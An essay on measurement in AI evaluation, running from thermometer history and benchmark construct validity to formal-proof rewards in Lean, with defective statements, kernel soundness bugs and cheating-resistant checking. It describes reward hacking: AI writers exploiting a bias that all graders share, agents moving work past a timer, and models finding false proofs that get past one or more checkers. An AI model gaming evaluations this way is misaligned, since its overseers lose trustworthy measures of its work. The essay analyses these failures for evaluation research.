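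The most natural category may also differ from the one somebody wants. A laboratory can grow diamonds with the same crystal structure as mined ones. To a drill maker they are the same material, but many people who buy engagement rings will pay far more for a mined diamond. An AI that identified diamond by its structure would work well for the drill maker but not for a jeweller selling to those buyers.

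Duration is a very strong candidate for a natural abstraction, since an agent can hardly plan without representing time. A program's running time is a less clear candidate, because it also depends on which events count as the start and the finish. If an agent moves work into a second queue or postpones a calculation until the timer has stopped, the timer still measures a real duration, which any good model of the computer would contain. But the evaluator wanted the time until the answer was ready to use, and only the program's purpose determines when that is.

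## Objectives for which nature supplies no constant

The length of a second is agreed, even if evaluators may disagree about when a program has finished. Most of what people want from AI, such as good health, honesty or a well-written essay, has no unit that can be defined from a physical constant. Temperature also once had no agreed scale, but people learned to measure it.

### Thermometers that nobody could check

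Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, told this story in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on one of its chapters, sets out the basic difficulty. An eighteenth-century experimenter could see the height of a column of mercury but not its temperature. Working out one from the other takes a law:

temperature = f(height)

To test the law, the experimenter would already need to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of *nomic measurement*, from the Greek word for law.

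Thermometer makers could mark 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, then divide the space between into equal steps. But thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at both ends and disagreed in the middle. When mercury showed 50, alcohol showed 44 and water showed 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, assuming that the mixture's temperature would be halfway between the two. On a scale where water boils at 80, the mixture should have been at 40. Mercury showed 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. His assumption holds only if every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton denied that it does, and nobody could settle the question without a thermometer they already trusted.

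In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test that required no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree in the same situation. Regnault varied details that should not matter and looked for disagreement. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, mercury in ordinary glass showed 354.0 and mercury in a crystal tube showed 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. Regnault therefore used only air thermometers to measure temperatures above 100 degrees.

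The test needs several instruments of each type and a quantity that has only one value in any given situation. Chang points out that no experiment can prove that a quantity meets the second condition. Temperature meets it well enough, but it is doubtful whether an essay has a single level of quality that every competent reader should find. The test may also produce no winner or several winners. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault showed air thermometers to be more consistent than their rivals, but did not show that they were right. Later scientists used them to help develop better theories of heat, and then used those theories to correct the thermometers. Chang calls this *epistemic iteration*.

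Nobody gained if Regnault's thermometers read high. Now suppose five AI graders score essays out of ten, and an AI writer earns their average score. Each grader's score is

score = quality + error that all graders share + grader's own error

If five graders give an essay that deserves a 6 scores between 5.9 and 6.1, they agree closely enough to pass Regnault's test. The writer then discovers that all five add 3 points for a confident tone, and a worse essay that deserves a 5 now gets scores between 7.9 and 8.1. The graders still pass, because the test detects only errors that differ between graders, while optimisation increases the error they share. An evaluator can still use Regnault's method by changing something the writer couldn't prepare for, such as adding a grader trained on different data after the essay is finished. That helps only if the new grader doesn't also reward a confident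 tone.

### A precise score for the wrong thing

Consistent instruments can mislead. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C and then expands, so a water thermometer gives about the same reading at 0 °C as at 8 °C. Comparing a hundred water thermometers with each other would not reveal the problem, because they would all give the same reading.

Such an instrument lacks what psychologists call *construct validity*. A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several ways to check for it. One can ask whether the questions cover every important part of the ability, whether scores predict later performance, and whether they correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities but not of different ones.

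One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The competition's authors choose numbers that are easy to work with, so the scores don't predict how a model copes with larger ones. Invented figures show how badly this can go. Suppose a model gets 98 per cent of calculations right with small numbers and 20 per cent with large ones, and half of its users' calculations involve large numbers. A benchmark of 10,000 questions with small numbers gives a score of 98 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The users' success rate is

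0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 20 = 59 per cent

The score is wrong by 39 points, more than a hundred times its margin of error. Asking a million such questions would shrink the margin of error to 0.03 points, but the score would still be wrong by 39 points.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers also had no standard to check their judgments against. When two of them read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

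### What a number has to predict

John Wentworth, who wrote about pointing an AI at the right variable, has also asked what makes a thermometer so useful. He imagines building one by training a neural network to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel when they stick their fingers in them. A real thermometer is better than this network because its output is a single number with a clear meaning, and because that number reliably predicts something else: when two objects at different temperatures touch, the hotter one cools and the colder one warms.

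Many AI graders resemble the finger network, because developers train them to reproduce people's ratings. Wentworth was criticising a similar plan for *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, in which a network learns to imitate researchers' explanations. He argues that the hard part is noticing a pattern that a simple number can predict. People have to discover which quantities can do this and can't choose them for convenience. A reader replied that optimisation will do more harm to goals that lack a natural measure.

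Prediction is a stricter test than agreement, because an essay score would have to forecast something like whether readers can later explain the argument. But the forecast may fail once somebody acts on the score. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. A large trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths, even though the heartbeat readings were correct. The readings would also be correct if Armstrong's weather AI filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

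### Measuring the people who build AI

Barney and Fisher (2017), in *Avoiding AI Armageddon with metrologically-oriented psychometrics*, proposed to make AI safer by applying psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits and abilities, to its developers. They wanted to screen computer scientists for moral reasoning, and to measure how well teams catch one another's mistakes and whether an organisation's culture is sound. They argued that companies such as Enron collapsed partly because nobody measured these things.

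Their method builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In Rasch's model, a person with ability b answers a question of difficulty d correctly with odds of

odds = e^(b − d)

If Anna has an ability of 2 and Ben an ability of 1, Anna's odds of success on any question are e, or about 2.7, times Ben's. Their chances of success are 73 and 50 per cent on a question of difficulty 1, and 88 and 73 per cent on one of difficulty 0. The difficulty cancels out of the comparison, much as the magnetic field cancels out of the Kibble balance, so different sets of questions can place people on the same scale. A former chair of Europe's association of national metrology institutes has called this a specifically metrological approach.

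Barney and Fisher acknowledge that they had not tested their proposal in any AI organisation. They also describe patent-pending apps for this kind of measurement and coaching. A more serious doubt is whether job applicants' answers can be trusted. Answers that fit Rasch's model line up along a single scale, but the fit doesn't establish what the scale measures. An applicant who works out which answers score well will get a high score that still fits the model, so the test may measure skill at taking it. Even truthful answers would be weak evidence about the AI that the applicant goes on to build. Barney and Fisher note that most risks to hospital patients come from well-meaning staff who lack skills, make mistakes or are tired. This is a better argument for their plans to measure teams than for screening applicants' morals.

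A later proposal, *Beyond Benchmarks*, would apply psychometrics directly to AI systems to measure traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Its core assumption is that complex abilities show reliably in what a system writes. Training can break this link, because developers who reward a model for its honesty score reinforce any answers that raise the score, and a dishonest model could also give those answers.

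### Proof as a reward

Mathematics offers something closer to a constant of nature. Whether a statement follows from a set of axioms doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and no agent can change it. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. A designer can give a reward of 1 for a proof the kernel accepts and 0 for anything else.

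*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), which examines the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates three things: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking program works correctly, and whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. They correspond fairly well to parts of the system of units:

| | Kilogram | Proof reward |
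|---|---|---|
| What nobody can change | The Planck constant | What follows from the axioms |
| Definition | The fixed value of the constant | The formal statement |
| Realisation | A Kibble balance or silicon sphere | A run of the checker |

Specialists worked for decades on the single definition of the kilogram, whereas an AI in training may attempt many thousands of formal statements, each of which needs to be right.

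### Statements that miss the point

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems in 13 published versions, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a proof of the defect, such as a counterexample to the statement. The totals count some problems more than once because the versions overlap.

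Such defects can move scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements that nobody could have proved. Two AI models had solved none of the originals, but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones. A statement that is too weak rewards a model for solving an easier problem. In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the statement it proved was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

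Sometimes the original question is vague. Another system resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that these belong to seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of them. One of the others asks about the "density" of a set, which has three possible readings. The system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and the third remains open. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the first AI proof for that problem settled one version of a vague question. By the next day, people on the problem's forum had agreed that a different version was intended, and a user asked a second model to extend the argument to it.

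In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes, p + q = n. The misstated version uses p + q − n = 0, which looks equivalent. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy this equation for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested.

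A reader can find that mistake in a minute, but many statements are much longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked all of them, and the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is right. A false statement should have no proof, so the proof is good evidence against errors that would make the statement false, but it is no evidence against errors that make the statement easier to prove.

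AI reviewers can't yet replace human ones. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, an AI tried to prove three wrong statements and missed the errors through several rounds of checking. It kept proposing larger rewrites of its proofs until a person constructed counterexamples.

A correct formal proof may also differ from the argument people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the formal theorem, but checking it doesn't verify the written proof.

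### Checkers with faults

Lean's software has accepted false proofs as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how, in 2025, at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only because a fault let Lean report success without the usual kernel check. A second checker can correct such results. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a test with 492 conjectures about number sequences, one model had 147 accepted solutions. A second checker rejected solutions to five conjectures with defective statements and accepted two proofs on which the first checker had run out of resources, bringing the total to 144.

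Test designers now assume that the agent may cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom let only the text of a proof leave the agent's container. A tool called Comparator then checks that the text proves the exact statement they set and uses only three standard axioms, and it runs everything through a fresh kernel, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the container around them.

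That trust failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about number sequences. The disproof was false, but the kernel accepted it, even when it was checked through Comparator. A slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker written by another programmer in a different language, accepted it too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated faults and the proof exploited both. Lean's developers had a repair ready an hour after they received a report of the kernel's fault.

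De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work, because getting the proof past both checkers took two separate faults and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. But in September Lean's developers fixed three more faults, which OpenAI had found with its internal models. One of the resulting false proofs also got past nanoda, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). When a Kibble balance and a silicon sphere agree, they are unlikely to share an error, because nobody has searched for conditions that cause the same error in both. A capable model, however, can search for a false proof that both checkers accept.

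The possible errors also differ in size. Laboratories' kilograms disagree by some tens of micrograms, whereas a fault in a proof checker that lets an agent prove one contradiction lets it earn a reward of 1 on every task, since any statement follows from a contradiction. Proofs are much easier to recheck than last year's weighing is to repeat, because anyone can store them and run them again once the checker has been repaired. However, a model that has already trained on the false rewards keeps what it learned from them.

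### Beyond theorems

A proof can cover a practical task only through a mathematical model of it. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes AI systems that write down the rules of a game and then prove facts about it. The researchers planted errors to test the method. The proof checker Lean rejected all 12 invalid proofs. It accepted six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never occur, but a separate audit caught them. Neither Lean nor the audit detected errors in the rules of the game. A proof that a treatment is safe or a program is fast would have the same weakness, because it would apply to a model of the patient or the computer.

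Even within mathematics, no checker measures whether a theorem is worth proving. Adamczewski warns that most of the conjectures in *OEIS Open* have probably received little attention. One mathematician proposed 37 per cent of the conjectures in the collection. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked 68 problems he considered difficult and interesting, and called the choice "very personal and subjective". Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on a sample from *OEIS Open*, at 44 per cent. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on *FrontierMath Erdős*, at 3 per cent, although the standard of proof was the same.
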